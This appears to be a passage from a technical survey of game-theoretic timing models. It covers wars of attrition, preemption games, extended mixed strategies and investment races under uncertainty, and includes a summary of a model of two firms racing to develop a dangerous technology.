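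Christensen and Schultz (2024) reached the same result independently in a paper on Markovian equilibria in Dynkin games, a term they use for games that need not be zero-sum. They first let the players stop only at finitely many states, where Kakutani's theorem is sufficient, and then add more and more states. The equilibria of these simpler games converge to an equilibrium of the original game. This is like approximating continuous time with time grids, except that the grid restricts the states at which players can stop instead of the times. Christensen and Schultz suggest that the equilibria of the simpler games may be computable numerically.

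### When the players are not alike

An existence theorem does not guarantee a fight, because the equilibrium may be a pure one in which one player quits as soon as conditions worsen. In *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) study players whose payoffs fluctuate at random during the fight and who get different payoffs from quitting. They find that all Markov-perfect equilibria are in pure strategies, however small the fluctuations and the difference in quitting payoffs. Mixed equilibria survive if payoffs during the fight are deterministic or if the players get the same payoff from quitting.

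The market example suggests why. Suppose Adele's firm can sell its equipment for more than Ben's can, so that if each expected the other to stay forever, she would leave at 0.55 and he would leave at 0.5. Between these levels, Adele would stay only if Ben might quit. But he is happy to wait until 0.5, so she leaves at 0.55 without a fight.

The 2022 paper by Décamps and his co-authors nevertheless finds a mixed equilibrium in a duopoly whose firms have different liquidation values. It shows that when the players differ, any mixing must occur essentially at isolated points. The disagreement with Georgiadis and colleagues therefore probably depends on whether players can quit at such points. The chance that a player will quit at a particular level can be enough to make the rival bear the losses until then, whereas a moderate quitting rate spread over a range of levels cannot.

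It is hard to imagine a manager who quits at random whenever revenue crosses exactly 0.4 million dollars. But the simpler mixed equilibrium, in which rates vary smoothly, seems to require two identical firms, which do not exist in practice.

### Racing to ruin

In January 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated they would favour slowing AI development if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to motivate a model of two firms that develop a dangerous technology.

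Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops, which it can do only once. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently end all profits. The hazard rate λ depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both have stopped, they keep earning profits from the technology they have built, with no further risk of disaster.

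By developing for another short interval dt, a firm raises its future profits by a fraction g dt if the rival stands still, and loses everything with probability λ dt. It therefore wants to stop when λ exceeds g. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, this comparison gives two bounds on the leading technology:

- The ceiling is the point where λ reaches g for a firm whose rival is equally advanced and stands still from then on.
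- The floor is the point where λ reaches g for a firm whose rival never got started.

No equilibrium goes beyond the ceiling, because either firm can end the race there by stopping. The other firm sees it stop and wants to stop too. The floor holds because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never makes further development less attractive in percentage terms. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm without a serious rival. The firms stop either together at the ceiling or at different times below it.

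In one of their examples, a firm's potential revenue grows at 30 percent a year with its own technology, and its share of that revenue depends on its lead over the rival. With one set of parameters, the hazard starts at 0.2 per year and grows at 40 percent a year. The floor is then at 1.9 years, by which time the probability of a disaster is 44 percent, and the ceiling is at 3.5 years, by which time it is 78 percent. If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose 1.0 years, with a 22 percent risk. Competition therefore leads them to stop well after the date they would agree on, even when each firm immediately sees what the other does.

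### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, and the disaster can still happen.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1 per year, which is high enough to put the ceiling at time zero. A firm's profit rises at a rate of 50 percent a year from its own development and falls at a rate of 25 percent a year from its rival's. The interest rate is 10 percent. For every dollar of current annual profit, a firm is worth $10 if both stop now, $1.18 if both race forever, and $0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

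Endless racing is an equilibrium if firms take longer than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. At 15 years, the chance that a rival notices before disaster strikes is one in sixteen, so a firm gains nothing by stopping alone. The firms stopping together immediately is still an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

If news travels faster, a firm gains by stopping even if its rival will race until it hears about it. But each firm would rather stop second. When news takes two years on average to arrive, stopping first is worth 3.24 dollars, while a firm whose rival has just stopped can expect 5.45 dollars from racing until the news arrives and then stopping. The firms can then end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for news that the other has stopped.

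As the delay shrinks, the advantage of being second shrinks in proportion, but the cost of racing on together does not, so by the logic of c/v the firms must quit faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under a condition on long-run payoffs, that when news arrives fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most proportional to the average delay.

Doubts about whether the rival is rational do more damage. Suppose each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. With an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the probability that a firm is rational is below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever. Above 17 percent, the chance that two rational firms race for ever has an upper limit, which is about 4 percent when a firm is equally likely to be rational or crazy.

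Faster news can make the outcome worse. When the probability of rationality is about 8 percent, rational firms can stop together if the average delay exceeds 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about seven months, a firm does better by stopping first.

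These thresholds require very little trust and allow long delays because the race in the example is so dangerous that peace is worth more than eight times as much. A lower hazard would make stopping first less attractive, so the thresholds may be less reassuring for real developers than they look.

The results also depend on the hazard disappearing when development stops. If it instead persists at the level the technology has reached, a firm compares g with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows and r is the interest rate. A high but constant hazard then gives no reason to stop, because stopping does not remove it. In the earlier example with the growing hazard, λ′/(r + λ) never exceeds 0.4, while g is 0.8 for evenly matched firms, so the ceiling disappears. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume development, the threat of doing so could support either earlier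 stopping or longer races.

### When waiting pays

In all these games, delay is costly and each player hopes to outlast the other. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, study players who profit from waiting but do not want to be last. For example, two shops have stock bought before wholesale prices rose. Both make money while they keep the old retail price, but only as long as the stock lasts. When one raises its price, customers switch to the other, which may sell more but risks running out and annoying them.

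In a simplified version, each shop earns 1,000 dollars a week until it raises its price, which it must do within ten weeks, and the last to raise its price loses 4,000 dollars. If a shop plans to raise its price at week t, and its rival has done so by then with probability G(t), it expects to earn t − 4G(t) thousand dollars. For the shop to be indifferent between dates, G must rise by a quarter each week. Both shops therefore choose a date at random between weeks 6 and 10, and each expects to earn 6,000 dollars.

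No pair of fixed dates is an equilibrium. A shop due to move first would gain by waiting a little longer, as long as it still moved first. If both were due on the same date, either could avoid the risk of being last by moving slightly earlier. In the full model, where the rival's move can increase both sales and the penalty, Stańczak and Struski find a unique symmetric equilibrium, in which the dates are again random.

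They assume that each shop chooses its date at the start and keeps to it whatever the other does. This may suit repricing campaigns that shops schedule in advance. A shop that could change its plans might want to put off its own price change once its rival had moved, since it would be last anyway and might as well keep selling at the old price.

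## Preemption without uncertainty

Two firms can each enter a new market by permanently adopting a technology. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 15 million dollars a year while it is the only adopter, and 4 million a year once both have adopted. After t years the technology costs 200 · exp(−0.15t) million dollars, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Costs and profits are not random, and each firm sees immediately when the other adopts.

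*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) made a more general version of this game the standard model of preemption. In that version, the firms may earn profits before they adopt, and one firm's adoption may reduce the other's profits. The first adopter always gains more from adopting than the second does.

### From committed firms to rivals who react

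Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, had analysed two firms that weigh the falling cost against the profits they give up by waiting. The firms commit to their adoption dates at the start. In the example, a firm that delays saves money at a yearly rate of 20 percent of the current cost. One firm adopts after 6.5 years, when the technology costs 75 million dollars and this saving has fallen to 15 million a year. The other adopts after 15.4 years, when the cost is 20 million and the saving has fallen to 4 million a year. This is the only Nash equilibrium, apart from swapping which firm adopts first. Although the firms are identical, the equilibrium is worth 60.1 million dollars today to the first adopter and 27.9 million to the second.

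*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) equates commitment with the assumption that news of a rival's adoption takes infinitely long to arrive. A firm that has signed an installation contract it cannot cancel would be in much the same position. But a firm that can still change its plans has no reason to accept 27.9 million when its rival gets 60.1 million.

Let L(t), F(t) and M(t) be the leader's, follower's and joint payoffs if the first adoption comes at time t. The follower's best reply to an early adoption is always to wait until year 15.4, so before that date

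L(t) = 300 exp(−0.05t) − 200 exp(−0.2t) − 102.1,

M(t) = 80 exp(−0.05t) − 200 exp(−0.2t),

and F is 27.9 throughout. In millions of dollars:

| Year of first adoption | Cost at that date | L | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | −2.1 | 27.9 | −120.0 |
| 1.5 | 160 | 27.9 | 27.9 | −74.3 |
| 3 | 128 | 46.3 | 27.9 | −40.9 |
| 6.5 | 75 | 60.1 | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| 15.4 | 20 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 |

If Ben's firm plans to adopt after 6.5 years, Adele's firm can adopt a day earlier and take nearly all of the 60.1 million. Ben's firm would then rather adopt a day before hers, and the two keep undercutting each other until the date reaches T1, at 1.5 years, when L equals F. They stop there because any earlier, a firm would rather be second. So one firm adopts after 1.5 years and the other after 15.4, and each is worth 27.9 million.

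Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation. The first firm has lost its advantage of 32.3 million because it now pays 160 million for a technology that would have cost 75 million five years later. The second firm is no better off than under commitment.

### How far rents are equalised

Fudenberg and Tirole show that rent equalisation does not extend to every market with more than two firms. It does hold in the model in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014), where a firm's profit before it invests does not depend on how many rivals have already invested. In this model, however, firms' investment dates can bunch together.

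Suppose there are three firms. A single adopter earns 30 million dollars a year, two adopters earn 15 million each, and three earn 4 million each. The last firm adopts after 15.4 years, as before, and the race to be second brings the second adoption forward to 1.5 years. To be the only adopter for a time, a firm would have to adopt even earlier, when waiting saves at least 32 million a year. That is more than the 30 million it would earn alone, so the first two firms adopt together. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that economists have taken clusters of adoptions as a sign that firms learn from one another or benefit from one another's investment, whereas here each firm's investment only hurts the others.

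Rent equalisation also requires that firms can threaten to preempt at no cost. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite a 1988 result by Mills that when firms must invest in several steps separated in time, threatening to preempt is expensive, and equilibrium profits can be almost as high as a monopolist's.

Evidence that preemption speeds up adoption is thin, but Hoppe describes one study, by Genesove, of US daily newspapers that could switch to offset presses in the 1960s. A paper was less likely to switch if its only rival had left the market. That fits the theory, since the remaining paper had nobody to preempt.

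### Why ordinary mixed strategies fail

The undercutting argument gives a date, but not the strategies that lead to it. At T1 the leader's payoff is rising by 15.8 million dollars a year, so Adele will adopt then only if she expects that Ben would otherwise adopt almost immediately. A plan for Ben to adopt after 15.4 years covers only what he does once she has adopted. If he had no other plan, she would wait until year 6.5. Riedel and Steg find that several applied papers leave out the threat of almost immediate adoption that would keep her from waiting.

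Ben cannot plan to adopt at T1, because Adele would then rather follow. If both adopted at T1, each would lose 74.3 million. He also cannot plan to adopt at a fixed later date, because she would wait until just before it. He therefore has to randomise, adopting at a rate of at least L′/(L − F), as noted under wars of attrition.

To see what goes wrong, choose units in which L − F = t − T1 and L′ = 1. Ben must then adopt at the rate 1/(t − T1). A tenth of a year after T1 the rate is 10 per year, and a hundredth of a year after T1 it is 100. The probability that he gets from T1 + δ to T1 + ε without adopting is

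exp(−∫ dt/(t − T1)) = exp(−ln(ε/δ)) = δ/ε,

where the integral runs from T1 + δ to T1 + ε. Between one second after T1 and one day after it, for example, the probability is 1 in 86,400. As δ shrinks to zero, so does the probability. If Ben randomises at this rate from T1 onwards, he is certain to have adopted before any later date, however close. The distribution thus puts all its weight on T1 itself, and he is back to adopting at T1 for certain.

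Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proves this for the general adoption game. In that game, the follower's payoff F never falls as the first adoption moves later, so L rises at least as fast as L − F. The integral of L′/(L − F) is therefore at least as large as the increase in log(L − F), which is infinite because L − F starts from zero.

### Grabbing a dollar

Fudenberg and Tirole explain their remedy with a simpler game. A dollar lies between Adele and Ben. If one grabs it alone, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both grab it at the same moment, each loses 1. The game continues until somebody grabs the dollar.

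Suppose first that Adele and Ben can grab only on a grid of dates. Let q be the probability that each grabs in a given round, and V the amount each expects from the game. Adele gets 1 − 2q on average by grabbing now. If she waits, she gets nothing when Ben grabs and faces the same game again when he does not, so waiting is worth (1 − q)V. (Discounting would not change the result.) She is willing to randomise only if both amounts equal V. Since V = (1 − q)V, either q or V is zero. If q were zero, either player could gain by grabbing the dollar unopposed, so V must be zero. Then 1 − 2q = 0, which gives q = 1/2.

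The probabilities are then the same as for the two entering firms in the discussion of time grids. The players collide with probability 1/3, and each gets the dollar with probability 1/3. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

These chances do not depend on the length of a round, but the duration of the game does. The probability that the game lasts more than ten rounds is less than one in a million, so it will almost certainly end within ten days if rounds are daily, and within a hundredth of a second if each round lasts a millisecond. In the limit, as rounds shrink to zero length, they all take place in a single instant, and the three outcomes still have probability 1/3 each.

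A distribution over dates cannot represent this limit, because under such a distribution both players would grab at time zero with certainty and lose a dollar each.

No other pair of identical ordinary strategies is an equilibrium either. Let p be the probability that each player grabs at time zero. Adele can get almost 1 − p by grabbing a moment later, at a time when Ben has zero probability of grabbing. But if both follow the same strategy, they collide with probability at least p², so each expects at most (1 − 3p²)/2. The difference is smallest at p = 1/3, where it is 1/3. So a player can always gain about a third of a dollar or more by abandoning the common strategy. This also rules out symmetric approximate equilibria, as Laraki and colleagues note.

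### Many rounds in one instant

An extended mixed strategy restores information lost in the continuous-time limit by pairing an ordinary distribution G over stopping times with a function a(t) between 0 and 1. If play reaches time t and many rounds take place there, a(t) is the probability of stopping in each round. In the version by Riedel and Steg, a(t) can be positive only where G has reached 1, so a player with positive a(t) is sure to stop by the end of the rounds at t. A complete strategy has such a pair for every subgame.

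Suppose both players stop with probability a in every round. In a given round, a particular player stops alone with probability a(1 − a), both stop with probability a², and at least one stops with probability 1 − (1 − a)² = 2a − a². Rounds in which nobody stops only lead to further rounds, so the chances at the end of the instant are

- a(1 − a)/(2a − a²) = (1 − a)/(2 − a) that a particular player becomes the leader
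- a²/(2a − a²) = a/(2 − a) that both stop together.

With a = 1/2, all of these are 1/3.

The value of a in equilibrium comes from indifference. If Adele stops in a given round, she gets (1 − a)L + aM on average. If she waits through all the rounds, Ben is certain to stop at some point, and she gets F. Setting the two equal gives

a = (L − F)/(L − M).

In the dollar game, this is (1 − 0)/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is exactly F, however large the advantage of moving first, because the risk of collision offsets the potential gain from leading.

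In the adoption game a varies over time. If neither firm has adopted by the date in the first column, the chances are:

| Year | a | Adele leads | Ben leads | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 1.5 | near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | near 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 6.5 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At T1, L equals F, so the formula gives a = 0. Taken literally, this means nobody adopts at T1 and the outcome probabilities are 0/0. Fudenberg and Tirole instead use the limit of these probabilities as time approaches T1 from above. In that limit, each firm leads with probability 1/2 and they never adopt together. If Adele waits for any length of time, Ben adopts first and she gets F, which is no more than she gets by leading at T1. Ordinary mixed strategies could not represent this threat.

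If the two players' probabilities differ, the limit depends on their ratio. Suppose Adele's and Ben's probabilities both approach zero as t approaches T1, but hers is always twice his. Her chance of leading then approaches 2/3 instead of 1/2. Fudenberg and Tirole require both probabilities to leave zero with a definite positive slope, so that the ratio of the slopes determines the chances. Riedel and Steg drop this requirement because random payoffs are rarely so smooth. If the chance of leading has no limit, they use the midpoint between the highest and lowest values it keeps approaching.

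### What happens on ever finer grids

The extension rests on an analogy with rounds on a grid, but Fudenberg and Tirole worked it out only for the grab-the-dollar game, whose payoffs are constant. Steg objects that equilibria on a grid can depend heavily on the last period, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It was therefore unclear whether the adoption game on a fine grid would behave as Fudenberg and Tirole assumed.

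Steg shows that the adoption game has exactly one symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium on any time grid. As the grid's largest step shrinks to zero, the equilibrium's outcome probabilities converge to those of Fudenberg and Tirole, in every subgame and for every such sequence of grids.

To find the equilibrium on a grid, one works backwards. At late dates, when a follower would adopt as soon as possible, both firms adopt at once. At an earlier date, let V be what a firm can expect from the next date onwards if neither adopts now. If L is no larger than V, both wait. Otherwise each adopts with the probability s that makes the other indifferent,

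(1 − s)L + sM = sF + (1 − s)V,

which gives s = (L − V)/(L − V + F − M). If V were equal to F, this would be the a of the extended strategies. It remains to prove that V approaches F on fine grids.

A firm can always get at least F by letting its rival go first, so V cannot be lower than F. Suppose it were higher. By the indifference condition, a firm's expected payoff rises from one date to the next by s times the amount by which V exceeds F. If s were at least 0.1 and the excess at least 1 million dollars throughout a year, the payoff would rise by at least 1.2 million over that year on a monthly grid, by 36.5 million on a daily grid and by more than 3 trillion with steps of a second. But it can never exceed what both firms get by adopting together when the follower would adopt anyway. The excess must therefore disappear as the grid gets finer. (V could also escape by jumping above L, but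 Steg shows that it would then have to stay there, which the same upper bound rules out.)

At any given time between T1 and the follower's date, the adoption probabilities in any fixed number of subsequent rounds also converge to a(t). This justifies treating the rounds within an instant as repetitions of the same game. Before T1, both firms wait, and each expects a payoff of L(T1).

The agreement is even closer in the example because F is constant. V equals F exactly on any grid that contains the follower's date, and each firm adopts at a given date with probability exactly a. The timing does depend on the grid. Just after T1 the probabilities are tiny, so the firms go through many rounds before one of them adopts. With daily steps, the first adoption comes on average about 43 days after T1, and the firms adopt together in just under 1 percent of cases. With one-second steps, the average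 delay is about three and a half hours, and they adopt together about three times in 100,000. The delay shrinks only with the square root of the step, so adoption that is immediate in the continuous-time model can take many rounds on a fine grid.

### Taking turns

The theorem covers only symmetric equilibria. On a grid, there is also an asymmetric equilibrium in which the firms take turns. If nobody has adopted yet, Adele adopts at every even-numbered date after T1 and Ben at every odd-numbered one, and each waits at the other's dates. At her own dates, Adele would get only F by waiting, because Ben is about to adopt. At his dates, she would get M by adopting, which is worse than F. The same holds for Ben, so neither gains by deviating.

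When the game is played from the start, turn-taking leads to almost the same result as before. Whichever firm has the first turn after T1 adopts then, for a payoff close to L(T1), which equals F. But in later subgames, payoffs may not converge as the steps get shorter. Suppose neither firm has adopted by year 3, and each step lasts 1/n years. Year 3 is then date number 3n, when it is Adele's turn if n is even and Ben's if n is odd. Adele's firm is worth 46.3 million dollars if it is her turn and 27.9 million if it is Ben's, so her payoff alternates between these values as n increases. Any limit depends on which grids one chooses and on who starts.

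### Waiting together

Fudenberg and Tirole find another kind of equilibrium, without a race, which exists if the gain from preemption is small enough. The adoption game used to compare continuous time with time grids had such equilibria, but it had no preemption because the first adopter gained no more than the second. A variant of that game has both preemption and equilibria without a race.

Suppose each firm earns 10 million dollars a year before anyone adopts and 11 million once both have. If only one has adopted, it earns 17 million and the other 5 million. Adopting the technology in year t costs 120 · exp(−0.15t) million, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the firms race, the first adopts after 1.3 years and the second after 9.2, and each firm is worth 163 million dollars. If they instead adopt together after 21.2 years, each firm is worth 205 million.

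A firm that deviates from joint adoption does best by adopting alone after 8.2 years, which is worth 194 million. Joint adoption at any date from 9.4 to 21.2 years is worth at least as much to each firm, so it is an equilibrium. The new-market example has no such equilibria, because joint adoption there is worth at most 27.9 million, whereas a lone leader can get 60.1 million.

Steg adds some equilibria that Fudenberg and Tirole missed and that need only ordinary mixed strategies. In the variant, suppose both firms begin to randomise at year 5, when L is well above F and the required rate L′/(L − F) is therefore finite. They continue until year 8.2, when L stops rising. If neither has adopted by then, which happens about one time in three, they wait and adopt together after 9.4 years. Each firm expects 189 million dollars. In the new-market example, these strategies would not be an equilibrium.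 At year 6.5, a firm that had not yet adopted would want to do so for a payoff of 60.1 million dollars, because no continuation would give both firms that much.

None of the late equilibria is a limit of exact equilibria on grids, because joint adoption unravels on a grid, as it did in the earlier adoption game. Steg notes that joint adoption is still a limit of approximate equilibria.

This creates a conflict within Fudenberg and Tirole's approach. According to *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013), Fudenberg and Tirole regard an equilibrium that is better for both firms than all the others as the natural one to expect. In the variant, that equilibrium is joint adoption after 21.2 years. But the case for extended mixed strategies is that they reproduce exact equilibria on fine grids, and joint adoption does not meet that standard. One can defend late adoption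 by letting firms ignore very small gains, but the same tolerance would also allow approximate equilibria of the race that need no extended strategies.

### How much depends on the extension

Laraki and colleagues take roughly this view. They see no need to enlarge the set of strategies, because approximate equilibria in ordinary continuous time carry over to fine grids. In the new-market example, suppose Adele plans to adopt at T1 and Ben plans to adopt a day later if she has not. Adele could gain about 43,000 dollars by waiting almost until Ben's date, and Ben cannot gain by changing his plan. The first adoption again comes after 1.5 years, and both firms are worth 27.9 million dollars. Somebody has to assign the roles in advance, however.

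Others rule out collisions by assumption. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler use the grids of Simon and Stinchcombe, which allow only pure strategies, and add a random draw. If both firms try to adopt at the same instant, the draw selects one to succeed, each with probability 1/2, and the other can then reconsider. With two firms, the first adoption also occurs at T1 and payoffs are equal.

The date of the race and the equal payoffs therefore do not depend on extended mixed strategies. The choice of method matters if the game starts when L is already larger than F. Suppose the technology becomes available only in year 3, with the same costs and profits as before from then on:

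| Method | Value to Adele | Value to Ben | Chance that both adopt at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended mixed strategies | 27.9 | 27.9 | 12 percent |
| Random draw | 37.1 | 37.1 | none |
| Turn-taking, with Adele first | 46.3 | 27.9 | none |

Riedel and Steg object to random draws because the risk of investing at the same time is a main feature of such a race, and the draw removes it by assumption. A draw is reasonable if something in the market performs it, such as a regulator who grants one licence at a time. Otherwise, firms that would both rush in if a draw protected them have to hold back, and they lose 9.2 million dollars each in the example.

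The original objection was that the function a(t) had been made up without an underlying game. Steg's theorem answers this objection for two identical firms and payoffs without noise, because a(t) is what the firms do on a fine grid if they behave alike. The theorem does not explain why they should behave alike. It also requires conditions on the shapes of L, F and M, including that L overtakes F only once before the follower's date. Such conditions matter because *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology* (Tsay, 2012) shows that Fudenberg and Tirole's own assumptions do not guarantee that the preemption equilibrium exists.

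## Preemption under uncertainty

Adele's and Ben's firms can each enter a new market once, at a cost of 25 million dollars. Demand Y follows dY = 0.2Y dW, so it fluctuates without a trend. A firm earns 2Y million dollars a year while alone in the market, and each earns Y million once both are in. The interest rate is 4 percent. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) treats a model of this kind as one of the two standard models of investment races under uncertainty.

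### Three thresholds

Suppose Adele has already entered. An income of Y a year is worth Y/0.04 = 25Y, so Ben would get 25Y − 25 by entering now. He cannot undo entry, so he waits for higher demand. With a volatility of 0.2, Y² grows by 4 percent a year on average, the same as the interest rate, and it follows that a dollar payable when Y first reaches b is worth (Y/b)² today. A plan to enter at b is therefore worth (25b − 25)(Y/b)², which is largest at b = 2. Below that threshold the follower's payoff is

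F = 6.25Y².

If Adele enters alone, a permanent monopoly would be worth 50Y − 25. But Ben will enter when Y reaches 2, which will cost her 50 million dollars at that time, or 12.5Y² today. The leader's and joint payoffs are therefore

L = 50Y − 25 − 12.5Y² and M = 25Y − 25.

Setting L equal to F gives 3Y² − 8Y + 4 = 0, so Y is 2/3 or 2. Between these levels, each firm would rather lead than follow, and entering together is the worst outcome.

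A firm that was sure of entering first would wait until demand reached 1, rather than enter at 2/3. When demand is Y, a plan to enter at b is worth (50b − 25 − 12.5b²)(Y/b)² to that firm, which is largest at b = 1. If demand starts at 0.5, the sure leader's position is worth 3.1 million dollars and the follower's 1.6 million. If the firms race, one enters at 2/3 and each firm's position is worth 1.6 million. The race does not eliminate all the value of waiting, because a leader would already break even by entering at 0.59.

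Unlike the falling cost in the adoption game, demand may never reach the threshold. If demand starts at 0.5, the chance that neither firm ever enters is 1 in 4. If one firm enters at 2/3, the chance that the other ever follows is only 1 in 3.

Now suppose play begins at Y = 1, for instance because a regulator opens a market that was closed until then. L is 12.5, F is 6.25 and M is 0. With extended mixed strategies, each firm enters with probability (L − F)/(L − M) = 1/2 per round. They collide with probability 1/3, and each leads with probability 1/3. For other starting points between 2/3 and 2, the formula for the probability per round simplifies to 3/2 − 1/Y:

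| Demand Y | L | F | M | Chance of entering per round | Chance that both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.1 | 1.6 | −12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −8.3 | 0 (as a limit) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | −5.0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 21.9 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.8, the firms run a risk of 1 in 7 that both will lose 5 million dollars.

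More volatile demand raises all three thresholds. With a volatility of 0.3 instead of 0.2, they are 0.87 for the race, 1.38 for a sure leader and 2.76 for the follower. The range in which firms try to preempt each other also widens. Thijssen (2012) finds the same in numerical examples where demand can drop suddenly or tends to return to a normal level (*Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*).

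### Subgames that start at stopping times

Adele plans to enter when Y first reaches 2/3. The probability that this happens on any given date is zero, so plans for fixed dates cannot determine what happens if Y reaches 2/3 and nobody enters.

Riedel and Steg therefore let a subgame start at any stopping time ϑ. The players can then choose any stopping time from ϑ onwards, and they evaluate payoffs using the information available at ϑ. An ordinary game tree fits this description, because a node at date t corresponds to the stopping time that equals t if play reaches the node and infinity otherwise.

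A strategy then specifies a running probability G and a probability per round a for every stopping time at which a subgame can start. With so many starting points, a player's plans could contradict each other. For example, one subgame might start when demand Y first reaches 0.8, and another when Y first reaches either 0.8 or 0.4. If Y is now 0.5, it reaches 0.8 before 0.4 with probability 1/4, and the two subgames then start at the same time. Riedel and Steg require the two plans to be identical whenever this happens.

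Plans must also agree over time. Suppose Adele's plan from today gives a 40 percent chance that she enters before some later stopping time, and her plan from that time gives a 50 percent chance that she enters within the following year. Her plan from today must then give a 70 percent chance that she enters by the end of that year. The probabilities per round must also be the same in both plans.

A plan must allow probabilities to change after the subgame starts. In one of Riedel and Steg's examples, an American and a European play the grab-the-dollar game. The European has to convert the dollar into a fluctuating X euros, and each player loses one unit of their own currency if both grab at once. The American grabs with probability X/(1 + X) per round, which keeps the European indifferent between grabbing and waiting, and the European grabs with probability 1/2. The American's probability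 therefore has to change with the exchange rate. At X = 0.9, the European gets the dollar 36 percent of the time and the American 32 percent, although the dollar is worth less to the European.

### When both probabilities vanish

At Y = 2/3 each firm's probability per round, 3/2 − 1/Y, is zero. Fudenberg and Tirole would use the slopes of these probabilities to settle who leads, but the slopes do not exist here because 3/2 − 1/Y, like Y, is not differentiable in time. Riedel and Steg instead use the limit of each firm's chance of leading, or their midpoint rule if there is no limit. For identical firms the limit is 1/2, so each firm leads half the time.

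The midpoint rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it treats the players symmetrically and agrees with the limit whenever the limit exists. Players also have no reason to create an ambiguous limit on purpose, since Riedel and Steg show that a player who has a best reply also has one that is a pure strategy.

Now suppose the firms' costs differ, so that entry costs Adele only 20 million dollars while Ben still pays 25 million. Ben is indifferent between leading and following when Y reaches 0.74, but Adele would get 10.1 million by leading there and only 4.3 million by following. Just above 0.74, Ben enters with a probability of about 1/2 per round, which keeps Adele indifferent, and Adele enters with a probability near zero, which keeps Ben indifferent. In the limit, Ben would lead for certain. Adele would then want to enter before Y reaches 0.74 but as close to it as possible, so she would have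 no best reply.

Riedel and Steg avoid this by treating the threshold differently from the levels above it. At the threshold, 0.74, Adele enters with certainty and Ben stays out. Ben's probability of 1/2 applies only if she fails to enter. Leading is worth 10.1 million dollars to Adele, while following is worth 3.4 million to Ben, so the difference in costs ends rent equalisation. If Ben's cost were above about 26.2 million, he would not want to lead until Y had passed 0.8. Adele could then enter at 0.8, the level she would choose if she were sure of being the leader.

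### When firms are willing to wait

Riedel and Steg's existence theorem covers games in which the payoffs from leading and following are continuous over time, each player's payoff from leading rises in expectation, and following is never worse than stopping together. Such a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the first stop occurs at the first moment when both players would rather lead than follow. The theorem does not require Brownian motion or identical players.

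The entry example does not quite meet these conditions. A firm that waits gives up revenue of 2Y a year and saves 1 million dollars a year in interest on the entry cost. The leader's discounted payoff therefore rises on average only while Y is below 0.5, and falls between 0.5 and 2/3. Riedel and Steg prove this case separately. Waiting until Y reaches 2/3 is worth exactly F today, and F is higher than L at every level below 2/3.

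The proof works because L and F are equal at 2/3, so a firm that waits until then does equally well in either role. Showing that F is higher than L would not be enough, because a firm gets F only if its rival enters, and below 2/3 the rival does not intend to.

Continuity matters because a sudden jump in payoffs can make firms act before preemption begins. In another of Riedel and Steg's examples, two firms, Adele and Ben, can launch a new product, and the firm that does not launch keeps the old market to itself. Suppose that, discounted to today, launching is worth 20.5 million dollars to Adele now, rising towards 22.5 million. It is worth 10 million to Ben until he catches up with her technology, which happens at a rate of 0.2 per year. The old market is worth 11 million now, and its discounted value falls by 5 percent a year.

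Preemption begins only when Ben catches up. Whichever firm is left with the old market then will get, on average, 8.8 million dollars in today's money. Ben would rather launch now for 10 million than be that firm, and Adele would rather launch now for 20.5 million. Leaving the roles to chance would not make both firms willing to wait, because together they can expect at most 29.7 million by waiting, so one of them must expect less than it would get by launching now. One firm therefore launches at once, even though Ben would rather have the old market today than the new one. If payoffs were continuous, at least one firm would be indifferent between being first and being second when preemption began.

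Firms may also be able to avoid a race that seems imminent, but a later version of Steg's work on symmetric games gives conditions under which they cannot. Suppose that stopping together is never better than leading and never better than following, and that the players have equal payoffs in every subgame. Then neither player can expect more than they would get by choosing the best time to stop and receiving the smaller of L and F. Preemption is inevitable wherever L exceeds this bound. This lowers what the players can expect at earlier times, so the bound has to be recalculated. Steg proves that repeating this procedure leads to an equilibrium with as little preemption and as high a payoff as possible. In the entry example the bound is F, so identical firms with equal payoffs cannot avoid the race anywhere between 2/3 and 2.

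### The missing threat

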